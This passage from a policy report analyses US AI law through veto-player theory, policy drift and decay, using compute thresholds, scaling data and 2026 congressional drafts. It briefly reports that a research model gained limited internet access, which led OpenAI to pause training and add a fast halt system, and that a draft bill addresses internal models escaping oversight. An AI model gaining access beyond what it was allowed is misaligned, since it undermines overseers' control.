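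General law also restrains developers. In the United States, a person harmed by a model can sue for negligence, and perhaps for a defective product, though it is unsettled when software counts as a product. The injured person must show that the developer caused the harm. Damages come only after the harm has occurred, but the prospect of paying them may still persuade a company to delay a release. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make such suits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

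| Jurisdiction | Duties to disclose | Power to stop a release | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None specific to frontier models; access is voluntary | Export licensing, on contested authority | None specific to AI |
| California | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | None | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | None | None |
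| European Union | Documentation, risk assessments, incident reports | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model within the EU | None explicit |

Putting the law at 1 on a single scale of strictness hides the difference between these columns. A legislator may favor much more disclosure and still oppose giving any official the power to stop a model, so a winset for AI law needs at least two dimensions.

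### Measuring the trajectory

The scaling trajectory has no single measure, because capability, computing power and investment can grow at different rates. The research group Epoch AI tracks capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous high. Epoch had calculated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points represent a little over four months of progress.

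The index measures performance on tests, which may differ from usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch found that the two models roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when Epoch graded them by hand on tasks from its own work. The index doesn't measure danger either, so 174 cannot simply serve as the capability value in the harm formula used earlier.

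Computing power and spending are inputs to AI development. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year from 2010 to 2024. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Neither estimate covers the models of 2025 and 2026, so they establish a long trend but not its present pace.

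The most striking recent series is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

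Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. In a simple version,

*L* = *E* + *AC*^(−α),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, *E* is a floor that no amount of computing can lower, and *A* and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.05 and computing power grows fourfold every year. Each year's fall in loss is then 4^(−0.05), or about 93 percent, of the year before. To make the loss fall seven times faster through computing power alone, developers would need to increase it by a factor of 4⁷, about 16,000, every year. That is implausible, so better methods or data probably account for much of the acceleration. A law with a fixed computing threshold would not register such gains.

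OpenAI's record suggests that the trajectory steepened in 2026, as does the Epoch index, where Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend. However, OpenAI's record covers one company and one kind of text, and a given fall in loss does not correspond to a known gain in ability.

### When the law and the trajectory separate

Capability rose quickly in 2026 while federal statute barely changed, so *s*(*t*) moved and *x* stayed nearly still. Law can also change without slowing the trajectory. SB 53, for example, took effect in January, about when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. The law probably had nothing to do with the acceleration, and its disclosure duties were always unlikely to prevent one.

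Scaling can also slow without a new law. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

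The second pause lasted eleven days. At 14 points a year, a complete halt in progress for that long would have meant a loss of about 0.4 points on the Epoch index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the pause was at most a short interruption. But it shows that permission to train does not by itself produce training. OpenAI's managers could stop and restart without asking Congress, and the legal baseline was the same when they stopped as when they restarted. Someone who treats continued scaling as the status quo therefore has to assume that companies will keep using their permission, perhaps because they fear falling behind competitors.

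Expected laws may influence that choice before they pass. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the November midterms, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and connects the fall to the election. Share prices have many causes, but if investors did expect stricter rules, the cost of raising money for data centers could have changed without any change in statute.

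### What writers on AI have called the status quo

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) explicitly applies Tsebelis's theory to the American debate over lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without a human decision. Belfield takes the status quo to be a practice, rather than a law or a growth curve: AI researchers generally did not work on such weapons, and few American AI organizations developed them for the government. The government and some managers wanted widespread collaboration. Belfield argues that this change required government, management and employees to agree, and that many employees refused.

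Belfield's main example is Google's work on Project Maven, a Defense Department program. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield suggests that managers and officials thought they were the only two players and were unprepared for a third. He attributes the employees' success to their cohesion and to the distance between their views and the government's, two of the factors that Tsebelis associates with policy stability. The employees also had bargaining power because AI specialists were scarce, and Belfield warns that this power could weaken as more people trained in the field.

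Belfield's status quo is what this report calls a default outcome. The law permitted research on autonomous weapons, but if the three players could not agree, the researchers would continue to abstain from it. The employees' veto preserved that refusal, whereas a veto in Congress can preserve a company's permission to build under much the same law.

The weak point is the claim that every actor must agree. Google's employees could block Google, but the government could turn to another company. Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The contract suggests that one company's refusal cannot preserve an industry's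 practice when the government has other suppliers, though it is not evidence that OpenAI builds autonomous weapons.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) distinguishes institutions from technology. He describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which states have little capacity for preventive policing or global governance. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of that condition. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. His "default" is closest to the legal baseline because it describes existing institutions, while the technological development that would make it dangerous is a trajectory.

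Other writers rely on a baseline without calling it the status quo. The Congressional Research Service asks Congress to consider whether to maintain the voluntary approach, so its point of comparison is the rules in force. The Center for American Progress focuses more on the default outcome, because it fears that a company without the president's approval will be unable to release its model. Hashim and colleagues use the trajectory when they object that most measures in one federal draft would take 18 months to come into effect. At the rate Epoch measured, the best models would gain another 21 points in that time.

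## Policy drift: when an unchanged law has changing effects

While Congress considers new AI bills, its older laws stay in force, and their effects can change as the technology does. Policy drift is a change of this kind that benefits some people and harms others. In the notation used earlier, the rule *x* stays fixed while the circumstances *s*(*t*) change, and the people affected disagree about whether the new outcome *y*(*t*) is better than the old one.

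### How doing nothing changes policy

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the idea of policy drift to challenge most scholars' view that the American welfare state had survived conservative attacks since the 1970s. The country's many veto players helped explain its apparent survival. Hacker agreed that most programs had kept their rules, but the programs dated from a time when the main risk to a family was that the father would lose his income. Since then, single-parent families had become more common, and less skilled men earned less and were more likely to lose their jobs permanently. The same rules therefore covered a smaller share of the risks people faced, and opponents of the welfare state could get much of what they wanted by blocking updates.

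One of Hacker's examples is a 1974 law that mainly regulated company pensions. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. As states tried to extend health coverage, companies rushed to set up such plans, which let them escape state rules and avoid sharing medical costs with other firms. After that, they only had to keep Congress from changing the clause. Any change needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so opponents could block it by winning over just one of them.

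Hacker and Pierson extended the argument to Congress as a whole in a 2010 article on "winner-take-all politics." In Farrell's summary, the filibuster obstructs new laws and also causes problems for existing ones. According to an essay in The American Prospect, "even if Congress can't pass new laws, things don't stay the same."

A count of new laws misses such changes. Hacker criticizes studies of formal policy for treating the defeat of President Clinton's health plan as a "nonevent," although private coverage was shrinking and the plan would have made up for it. Tsebelis's labor-law test has the same limitation, since a government that passes no labor laws looks stable even if the old ones protect fewer workers every year. Tsebelis's theory is about legislation, so this doesn't refute it.

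Hacker distinguishes drift from two other ways of changing policy without repeal. In conversion, the people who apply a rule put it to a new use. In layering, lawmakers add a new policy beside the old one. He expects drift where a rule is hard to reinterpret and the political system makes it hard to replace.

### The minimum wage since 2009

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and the law does not adjust it for inflation. It has since lost 34 percent of its value, according to CBPP's *The Minimum Wage*, a think-tank guide. Estimates vary with the dates and the price index. Zipperer's *Real value of the minimum wage (adjusted for inflation)* reports a loss of 30 percent over 15 years, in January 2025 dollars. With a 34 percent loss, $7.25 now buys what $4.79 bought in 2009, and Congress would have to raise the wage to about $10.98 to restore its value.

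Suppose there are two veto players, one who wants a minimum wage of $5 and one who wants $9, with all amounts in 2009 dollars. In 2009 they cannot agree on any change from $7.25, because the first accepts only cuts and the second only increases. Inflation then lowers the real wage. When it has fallen to $6, the first player still vetoes every increase, and when it reaches $5, that player has exactly the policy it wanted without passing any legislation.

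If inflation continues, the real wage drops below both ideal points. At $4.79, the player whose ideal is $5 would accept any wage up to $5.21, or about $7.89 in today's money, so a small increase could pass. Further inflation now hurts both players, which makes it policy decay instead of drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020) argue in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that drift can move the status quo to where change becomes possible even if the lawmakers and their preferences stay the same. But the real proposals are much larger. McMorris (2026) reports in *Workers Push Congress for a $25 Federal Minimum Wage* that Democrats in Congress are pushing a bill for $25 an hour, which is about $16.50 in 2009 dollars and more than either player in the example would accept.

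State and local minimum wages are also part of the policy. *The $7.25 Minimum Wage Myth* (Bourne and Miller 2026) averages the minimum wages that apply across the country, weighted by working-age population. The average rose from $7.45 in 2010 to $12.13, an increase of 8 percent after inflation. These figures imply that prices rose by about 51 percent, which would cut the value of a fixed wage by about a third, consistent with the other estimates for the federal minimum. The average rose because many states added a higher minimum of their own, an example of layering. But 20 states still effectively have a minimum of $7.25, according to CEPR's *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low*. In those states, inflation still lowers the real minimum every year while the veto in Washington blocks an increase.

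### What the losers do next

Galvin and Hacker asked how drift affects later politics. They studied four American policies whose effects had moved far from their original purposes.

| Policy | What changed | Later reform |
|---|---|---|
| Labor law (1935) | Private-sector union membership fell from about a third of workers in the 1940s to 6.4 percent in 2018 | None since 1959 |
| Health insurance | The share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost 10 percentage points from 2000 to 2007 | Affordable Care Act, 2010 |
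| Welfare for poor families (1935) | The number of families receiving aid grew fivefold from 1962 to 1995 | Overhaul in 1996 |
| Disability insurance (1956) | Recipients rose from 0.18 percent of the workforce in 1957 to 4.7 percent in 2016 | No fundamental reform |

In every case, the groups that had relied on the old policy had to adapt, and new groups formed to represent people it served badly. Both the old and new groups looked for ways around the rule they could not change. The Supreme Court has long held that federal labor law stops states from regulating even activities that the law "arguably" covers. Workers' advocates therefore turned to state employment laws, which give rights to individual workers instead of unions. New organizations recruited farm workers, domestic workers and others excluded from the federal law.

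These solutions caused new problems. If a state guarantees something that a union would otherwise have to bargain for, workers have less reason to join a union. Some union contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, which can deprive workers of their rights under state law.

Drift can also begin to harm the groups that supported it. Health insurers had long opposed reform, but by the 2000s they were losing business as small employers dropped coverage and large ones financed their own plans. Hospitals were treating more patients who could not pay. Insurers and hospitals also feared that a growing movement for government insurance might succeed, so parts of the industry helped Democrats write a more limited law that kept employer-based insurance. Employers who opposed unions did not face similar pressure, and labor law did not change.

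The study cannot show how often drift leads to reform, because Galvin and Hacker chose only cases in which drift had occurred. They also accept that drift was not the only cause of reform. Republicans won Congress two years before the welfare overhaul, and the health law followed a financial crisis and a Democratic victory. Disability insurance is also an impure example of drift, because part of its growth came from a 1984 law and new screening rules that made it easier to qualify. The cases are better evidence of the form reform took. The health law was built around the employer-based system that earlier reformers had failed to replace.

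### Does AI law drift?

Policy drift can occur only where a rule already exists. A country without a minimum wage may have falling wages, but it has no minimum wage for inflation to erode. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, which is an absence of policy rather than drift, even if the consequences grow as models improve.

Hacker sometimes uses "drift" more broadly, counting new risks that no program covers as part of the decline in protection. By that definition, American safety law as a whole would drift whenever a dangerous technology appeared, and the term would no longer distinguish a law that has stopped working from the absence of a law.

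Deliberate refusal is different again, because it describes what lawmakers do rather than what happens to a rule. Lawmakers can refuse to update an old law, which causes drift, or refuse to pass a first one, which does not. Senators filibustered labor-law reforms in 1992 and 1994 that had majority support in both chambers, so the resulting drift was deliberate. But Galvin and Hacker stress that drift does not require anyone to block an update. Lawmakers may lack the votes or care more about other bills. The eleven AI bills that stalled after committee and never reached the House floor could reflect either refusal or a crowded calendar.

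Lawmakers may also not know that a law's effects have changed. This could explain why an obscure provision in an older law stays as it is, but it is a poor explanation for Congress's inaction on AI, since its committees have spent months on the subject. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023), an article on court cases about outdated rules, argues that intent is easier to infer when a change was predictable. Legislators who fix a sum in dollars can expect inflation to erode it, but few legislators in the 1970s could have foreseen online services.

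The article distinguishes fixed numbers, such as a minimum wage of $7.25, from fixed categories, such as "employee." American unemployment insurance excludes independent contractors, so it has covered a smaller share of workers as app-based work has grown. General laws that affect AI contain many such categories. If courts decide that software is not a "product," for example, product-liability law will apply to a shrinking share of the things that can injure people.

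Export law is an example of how drift can end in conversion. As foreign customers came to use software remotely, a fixed idea of an "export" covered less of what the law was presumably meant to control. The House passed a bill to update the law, but Commerce, in its June letter to Anthropic, applied the existing law to remote use without waiting for the Senate. The change came from a new interpretation of the same statute. If the courts reject that interpretation, the gap in coverage will return.

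### A fixed line at 10²⁶ operations

Numerical thresholds, such as the 10²⁶ computing operations in California's SB 53, are the clearest place to look for drift in AI law. The number of developers above that threshold depends on how quickly they increase their computing power. Sevilla and Roldán's estimate of a four- to fivefold increase each year is a starting point, though it may be out of date.

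Suppose the largest developer's biggest model used 8 × 10²⁶ operations, the next developer's used half as much, and so on down a long list, with three developers above the law's threshold today. If they all increase their computing fourfold every year, two more will cross the threshold each year, and the law will cover nine after three years. It would cover ten with fivefold growth, and six if computing only doubled each year. At fourfold growth, any company whose largest model used just over one sixty-fourth of the threshold will be above it in three years.

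Better methods have the opposite effect. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says algorithms become around 400 percent more efficient each year, but gives no source. Taken literally, that figure means developers can do the same work each year with a fifth of the computing power they needed the year before.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
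|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with fourfold growth | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Operations needed to match a model now at the line | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²³ |

After three years, a newcomer could match a model that is at SB 53's compute threshold today using less than a hundredth of the compute, and the law would not apply to it. The law would also cover three times as many developers as before. The threshold would therefore include too many companies if legislators wanted to regulate only the few at the frontier, and it would miss more and more models if they wanted to regulate every model above a certain level of danger.

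Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make both complaints about SB 1047, an earlier California bill with the same threshold, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics said the bill would cover ordinary models as computing became cheaper, and its sponsors responded by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models because it reasoned longer before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

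They propose regulating large developers instead of individual models, perhaps those that spend at least a set amount each year on AI research or computing. This would cover a small but capable model if a large company made it. But a spending threshold is also a fixed number. Cottier and colleagues put the growth in the cost of the largest training runs at a factor of 2.4 a year. If companies' spending grew as fast, a company that now spends a thirteenth of the threshold would cross it within three years.

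Drift is faster in AI than in Galvin and Hacker's cases, where it was usually slow and hard to notice. The minimum wage took many years to lose a third of its value. With fourfold annual growth, a fixed computing threshold loses a third of its size relative to the largest models in less than four months. Companies and their critics may therefore notice drift sooner, although legislatures don't necessarily act faster.

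### Who can move the line

Judges seldom update a drifting rule, and *Litigating Policy Drift* gives several reasons. Courts do not want to appear to be writing laws, and they value clear rules that people can plan around. Someone who sues must also show that the policy caused a specific injury, which is difficult when its effects have changed gradually over decades.

The article's main exception is about sales tax. In 1992, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that a state could collect the tax only from companies with a physical presence there. Online shopping later made this rule very costly for the states, and in 2018 the Court abandoned it in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. The justices were free to replace the rule because it was part of the Court's own reading of the Constitution. They could strike down a statutory threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not raise it to 10²⁷.

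After *Wayfair*, states adopted their own fixed thresholds, typically $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions a year. The effects of these thresholds also drifted, as the growth of online shopping pushed more small businesses over them. South Dakota repealed its transaction threshold in 2023.

A court or agency may have more influence over the words around the number. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it is unclear what counts as training compute, and ask, for instance, whether it should include the computing used to produce artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate its data. The model exceeds the threshold only if both count, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Whoever settles that question can change what the law covers without changing the threshold.

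Agencies can update rules more openly if a statute gives them the power. When the Labor Department proposed a rule in October 2022 that would classify more workers as employees, companies that would have had to pay for those workers' benefits sued and lobbied against it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider letting a regulator revise a computing threshold regularly, but they doubt this would be enough, because computing is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

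Automatic updating has the same difficulty. Legislators often tie benefits to inflation so that they will not have to vote again, and they could similarly have the threshold quadruple every year to keep up with the largest models. In the example, the law would then continue to cover three developers. But after three years the threshold would be 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations, 8,000 times what a developer would then need to match a model at today's threshold. Indexing would stop the law from covering more developers, but it would exempt capable models faster than a fixed threshold would.

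## Policy decay: when change gives every side a reason to act

Policy drift can last for decades because someone who gains from it can block a repair. Policy decay occurs when a rule fits the world less and less well in a way that leaves every policymaker worse off. Nobody with a veto then wants to keep the rule as it is, although they may disagree about what should replace it.

American traffic law decayed when cars arrived. The rules of the early twentieth century were not written for them, and drivers killed thousands of children. Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, point out that all parties wanted fewer deaths and agreed that the law had to change. But there were many ways to change it, and the new rules reflected the balance of political power, which favored drivers over pedestrians.

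Callander and Martin ask why Congress keeps passing laws. In standard theory, a policy cannot change if it lies between the ideal points of the most extreme players who can block a bill. Callander and Martin call this range the gridlock interval, and on a single scale it is the same as the core. The theory implies that Congress should eventually move every law into this range and have nothing left to change. Yet Congress has passed more than 20,000 statutes since 1789 and still passes several hundred every two years. Many are ceremonial, but many are not, and elections usually move the interval too little to explain the substantive ones. Callander and Martin argue that changes in the world keep creating new work for Congress.

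### A proposer, a voter and an aging law

Callander and Martin model bargaining between a proposer and a voter, whom they mostly think of as Congress and the president. A policy has two dimensions. The players disagree about its position *x* on a left-right scale, where the voter's ideal point is 0 and the proposer's is some positive number π. Both want its quality *q*, or how well it works, to be as high as possible. The highest quality is 0, and quality falls by λ in every period unless the players pass a new law. The proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the voter refuses, the old policy stays in place with its lower quality.

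Suppose the voter is short-sighted and has the utility −*x*² + *q*. Policy starts at the voter's ideal point with full quality. In the standard model, policy would stay there because any change would make the voter worse off. But if quality is about to fall by 0.09, refusing a proposal would leave the voter with a utility of −0.09. Accepting one that restores full quality and moves policy to *x* would give the voter −*x*², which is at least as good as long as *x* is no more than 0.3. The proposer therefore offers 0.3, and the voter accepts.

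Then quality falls by 0.09 again. Refusing now leaves the voter with −0.3² − 0.09 = −0.18, so the proposer can move policy to √0.18, or about 0.42. After quality has fallen *t* times, policy is at √(λ*t*), unless it has already reached the proposer's ideal point, where it stops. The table assumes that this point is 1.

| Falls in quality | Policy if the voter accepts every offer | Voter's utility after accepting | Voter's utility after refusing every offer |
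|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.42 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.52 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| 12 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.08 |

Gridlock breaks because the voter can no longer keep what it had. Its veto preserves the old law's text but not its quality, and only the proposer can offer a repair. Both players would gain if the proposer restored the law at 0, but the proposer can instead move the repaired law toward its own ideal point until the voter gains nothing from the repair. If the voter wrote the bills, it would propose 0 with full quality, and the other player would accept. The school officials in Romer and Rosenthal's model had the same advantage when the fallback budget was low. Here the fallback worsens on its own, so the proposer gains a new advantage every period.

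The players repair each fall in quality before it takes effect, so an observer might see only a president who keeps giving ground to Congress for no apparent reason.

Under this utility function, a far-sighted voter gains nothing by holding out for a better deal, because each fall lowers its utility by 0.09 whether or not the players have repaired the earlier ones. It also can't credibly threaten to refuse forever. After twelve falls it would be worse off than at the proposer's ideal point, and both players know that it would give in by then. If each further fall lowers the voter's utility by more than the last, waiting weakens the voter and policy moves even faster.

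Both players would do better with a lasting compromise. Suppose each gives equal weight to two years, and the proposer's loss in each year is (1 − *x*)². If policy moves to 0.3 and then to 0.42, the voter loses 0.270 in total and the proposer loses 0.821. If policy instead stayed at 0.36 with full quality in both years, the voter would lose 0.259 and the proposer 0.819. But if the voter accepted 0.36, the next fall in quality would let the proposer ask for 0.47. The voter foresees this and refuses to go beyond 0.3. The proposer cannot make a binding promise to stop at 0.36, because a legislature usually cannot bind its successors.

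### When slow decay festers

Callander and Martin admit that their basic model produces too much lawmaking, since the players repair every problem immediately, so they add obstacles. If each proposal takes time or effort, the proposer waits until the gain justifies it, and quality declines in the meantime.

Unequal information can also cause delay. Suppose policy is at 0 and this year's fall in quality is either 0.01 or 0.09, with equal probability, but only the voter knows which. If the proposer asks for 0.1, the voter accepts in either case and the proposer loses 0.81. If the proposer asks for 0.3, the voter accepts only after the large fall. The proposer then loses 0.49 if the offer succeeds and 1.01 if it fails, or 0.75 on average, so a short-sighted proposer asks for 0.3. After a small fall, the voter refuses and the problem remains.

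A sudden crisis therefore gets an immediate response, while a slow one can go unaddressed as the damage visibly grows. The more it grows, the less likely the voter is to refuse a proposal. In the model, the voter does at least as well as it would if both players had the same information, because the proposer often asks for less to avoid a refusal. When the proposer sees the decay first, it knows exactly what the voter will accept, so problems don't go unaddressed.

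In Washington, the better-informed player is probably the president, whose agencies often learn of a problem before Congress does. The executive order of June 2026 could widen that gap for AI because it gives officials early access to some models. If Congress writes a bill without knowing what officials found, it may ask for too much and provoke a veto. But the companies probably know more than either branch, and the theoretical model doesn't account for an informed outsider who tells each side something different.

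Elections give the opposition another reason to refuse a deal. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, Callander and Martin (2024) assume that the public punishes a majority that fails to fix a problem. Their model makes the extreme assumption that the opposition takes power whenever a repair fails, which makes obstruction as effective as possible. When decay is small, the opposition would rather tolerate it and take power than accept a poor deal. The majority then has to offer a policy closer to the opposition's ideal point than the existing one, which they call negative leverage. When decay is large, it harms the opposition more than taking power would help it, and the majority gains as before.

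In the main simulation, a majority whose favorite policy is already in force makes concessions more than 94 percent of the time. If the policy in force is the opposition's favorite, the majority has nothing to concede, and the opposition obstructs about half the time. The agenda setter's advantage in the first model therefore depends on the setter being secure in its position.

### The four players as the law weakens

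The four veto players at 1.5, 3, 6 and 8 are on a single dimension, but a changing world can affect them in a similar way. When the law is at 1, the player at 1.5 limits the winset to points between 1 and 2.

A law's effective strictness is the strictness that would have produced the same harm at the original level of capability. In the earlier formula, a law with strictness 1 allows a yearly harm of 9 when capability is 10. If capability rises to about 14.4, the same law allows a harm of 13. That is more than the 10 that developers would have caused at first with no restrictions, so the law's effective strictness is 10 − 13 = −3.

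The player at 1.5 now has a far limit of 2 × 1.5 + 3 = 6. The others have limits of 9, 15 and 19, so the winset, which was between 1 and 2, is now between −3 and 6. The players hold the same vetoes and want the same outcomes as before, but their vetoes now protect much less. Who sets the agenda also matters more. Depending on the agenda setter, the outcome could once range from 1.5 to almost 2, and can now range from 1.5 to almost 6.

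The written law has to move further than these numbers indicate, because a new law must also offset the higher capability. An effective strictness of 6 now requires a written law at about 7.2, and even the player at 1.5 wants a written law at about 4.1.

The winset widened because the law was already laxer than any player wanted and then moved further from all of them. If its effective strictness had instead fallen from 5 to 2, the players at 1.5 and 3 would have gained and those at 6 and 8 would have lost. The winset would have been empty before and after, and policy would have moved three points without a vote, which is called drift. Callander and Martin note that in models where shocks push policy left or right, legislators can act only if the shock moves policy outside the gridlock interval.

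Adding a fifth veto player who welcomes rapid development would also change the result. If this player's ideal point were −1, its far limit would be 2 × (−1) + 3 = 1, and the other four could get no more protection than the law gave at first. If its ideal point were −3, it would already have exactly what it wanted and would veto any change. Growing capability therefore weakens the vetoes that protect a permissive law only if every veto player dislikes the results.

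Drift is easy to mistake for decay in practice. Callander and Martin give copyright law as an example of decay, because legislators wrote it before anyone trained language models on copyrighted material. But if an AI company can use books without paying, it gains at least part of what their writers lose. By Callander and Martin's definitions, that looks more like drift.

### Fear of a law that nobody can repeal

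Change can also make veto players more stubborn. In most legislatures, a new law becomes the status quo, so a player who agrees to a useful measure now may be unable to repeal it later.

Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, give the example of public spending. In a recession all parties may want to spend more, and in a boom all may want to spend less, but in normal times they disagree. Fiscal conservatives may therefore oppose an increase during a recession because they expect liberals to veto the cuts afterwards, and liberals may oppose cuts during a boom because they expect conservatives to veto later increases.

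Suppose a cautious legislator and a skeptical one both hold vetoes over a license for frontier models. A serious danger has appeared, and the license would benefit each of them by 2 this year. The danger has an even chance of continuing next year. If it continues, the license will again benefit each of them by 2. If the danger ends, the cautious legislator will still gain 1 from the license, but the skeptic will lose 6 and be unable to repeal it alone. The skeptic's expected total from a permanent license is 2 + ½ × 2 − ½ × 6 = 0. If the skeptic refuses now, the two can still adopt the license next year if the danger continues, which gives the skeptic an expected total of ½ × 2 = 1. The skeptic therefore votes against the license, even though it would help both legislators this year.

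An expiry date solves the problem. If the license lapses after one year, the skeptic gains 2 now and agrees to renew it only if the danger continues, for an expected total of 3. The cautious legislator would prefer a permanent license but still prefers a temporary one to none. Dziuda and Loeper find that expiry dates can improve the outcome when the shocks are temporary. Lawfare, a legal publication, similarly warns that state AI laws such as California's SB 53 are hard to repeal unless they contain an expiry date.

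The fear of being unable to repeal a law also reinforces itself. When players refuse changes more often, the existing law lasts longer, which makes it more important to have a favorable one in place, so they refuse even more often. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper 2016), the published version of the paper, shows that negotiations can break down completely even between players with almost identical preferences, if they are patient enough. Requiring more players to agree makes change harder still, because there are more players to persuade and each of them votes more defensively. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper 2018) concludes that earlier work underestimated how much checks and balances slow down change.

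Dziuda and Loeper also find that volatility makes players more polarized, whereas in Callander and Martin's basic model a changing world produces a steady flow of new laws. The results differ because the models assume different kinds of change. In Callander and Martin's model, policy decays in one direction, so nobody later regrets having repaired a law. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, circumstances can reverse, and a player may come to regret a measure it supported. AI could resemble either model. Capability is unlikely to fall, but the danger might if safeguards improve or early fears prove exaggerated. A legislator who expects the danger to fall has reason to refuse a permanent licensing requirement even while agreeing that models are dangerous now.

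Veto players may also agree on a poor measure because it will be easier to repeal. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, use this idea to explain why governments often regulate pollution with technology standards, although most economists think taxes would achieve the same result at lower cost. They quote a conservative writer who called a carbon tax "a one-way door". In the licensing example, suppose a clumsier license would give each legislator only 1 while the danger lasted, and both would want to repeal it afterwards. The skeptic would expect at least 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, compared with 1 from waiting, and so would accept the license. By the same reasoning, a crude computing threshold could pass where a better measure of danger would fail, although nobody has shown that legislators chose thresholds for this reason. Austen-Smith and colleagues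 expect such choices when circumstances are volatile and the players disagree moderately. Players who agree closely don't need a measure that is easier to repeal, while players who disagree strongly would not agree to repeal even the clumsy one.

### Two drafts in 2026

In 2023 and 2024 politicians in both parties said that AI needed federal rules, but Congress passed no comprehensive statute. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes repeated attempts that failed because of various political obstacles. The basic decay model cannot explain this, because it predicts an immediate repair. The extended models allow for delay, but for so many reasons that the delay alone doesn't favor any of them. The traffic deaths were also already visible, whereas the gravest harms that legislators feared from AI still lay in the future, so refusing a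 bill did them little harm at the time.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework would have to cover model security, responses to safety incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company might escape oversight. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A company that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

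In return, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use them, and the override would expire after three years. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

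Senate negotiators went further in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It too would override state AI laws.

The House draft drew immediate opposition. The House Democrats' commission on AI called it inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake". His group had begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state before the draft appeared. Some companies also objected. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many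 observers did not expect the draft to pass the House or even leave committee. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). By December, neither draft had become law.

### Is the override the agenda setter's price?

The drafts resemble the offers in Callander and Martin's model, if quality is how well safety rules fit current AI models and the left-right scale measures how much power moves from the states to Washington. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, but Democrats could filibuster a bill in the Senate. A Republican proposer would then offer the safety duties that both sides wanted and ask for the override in return.

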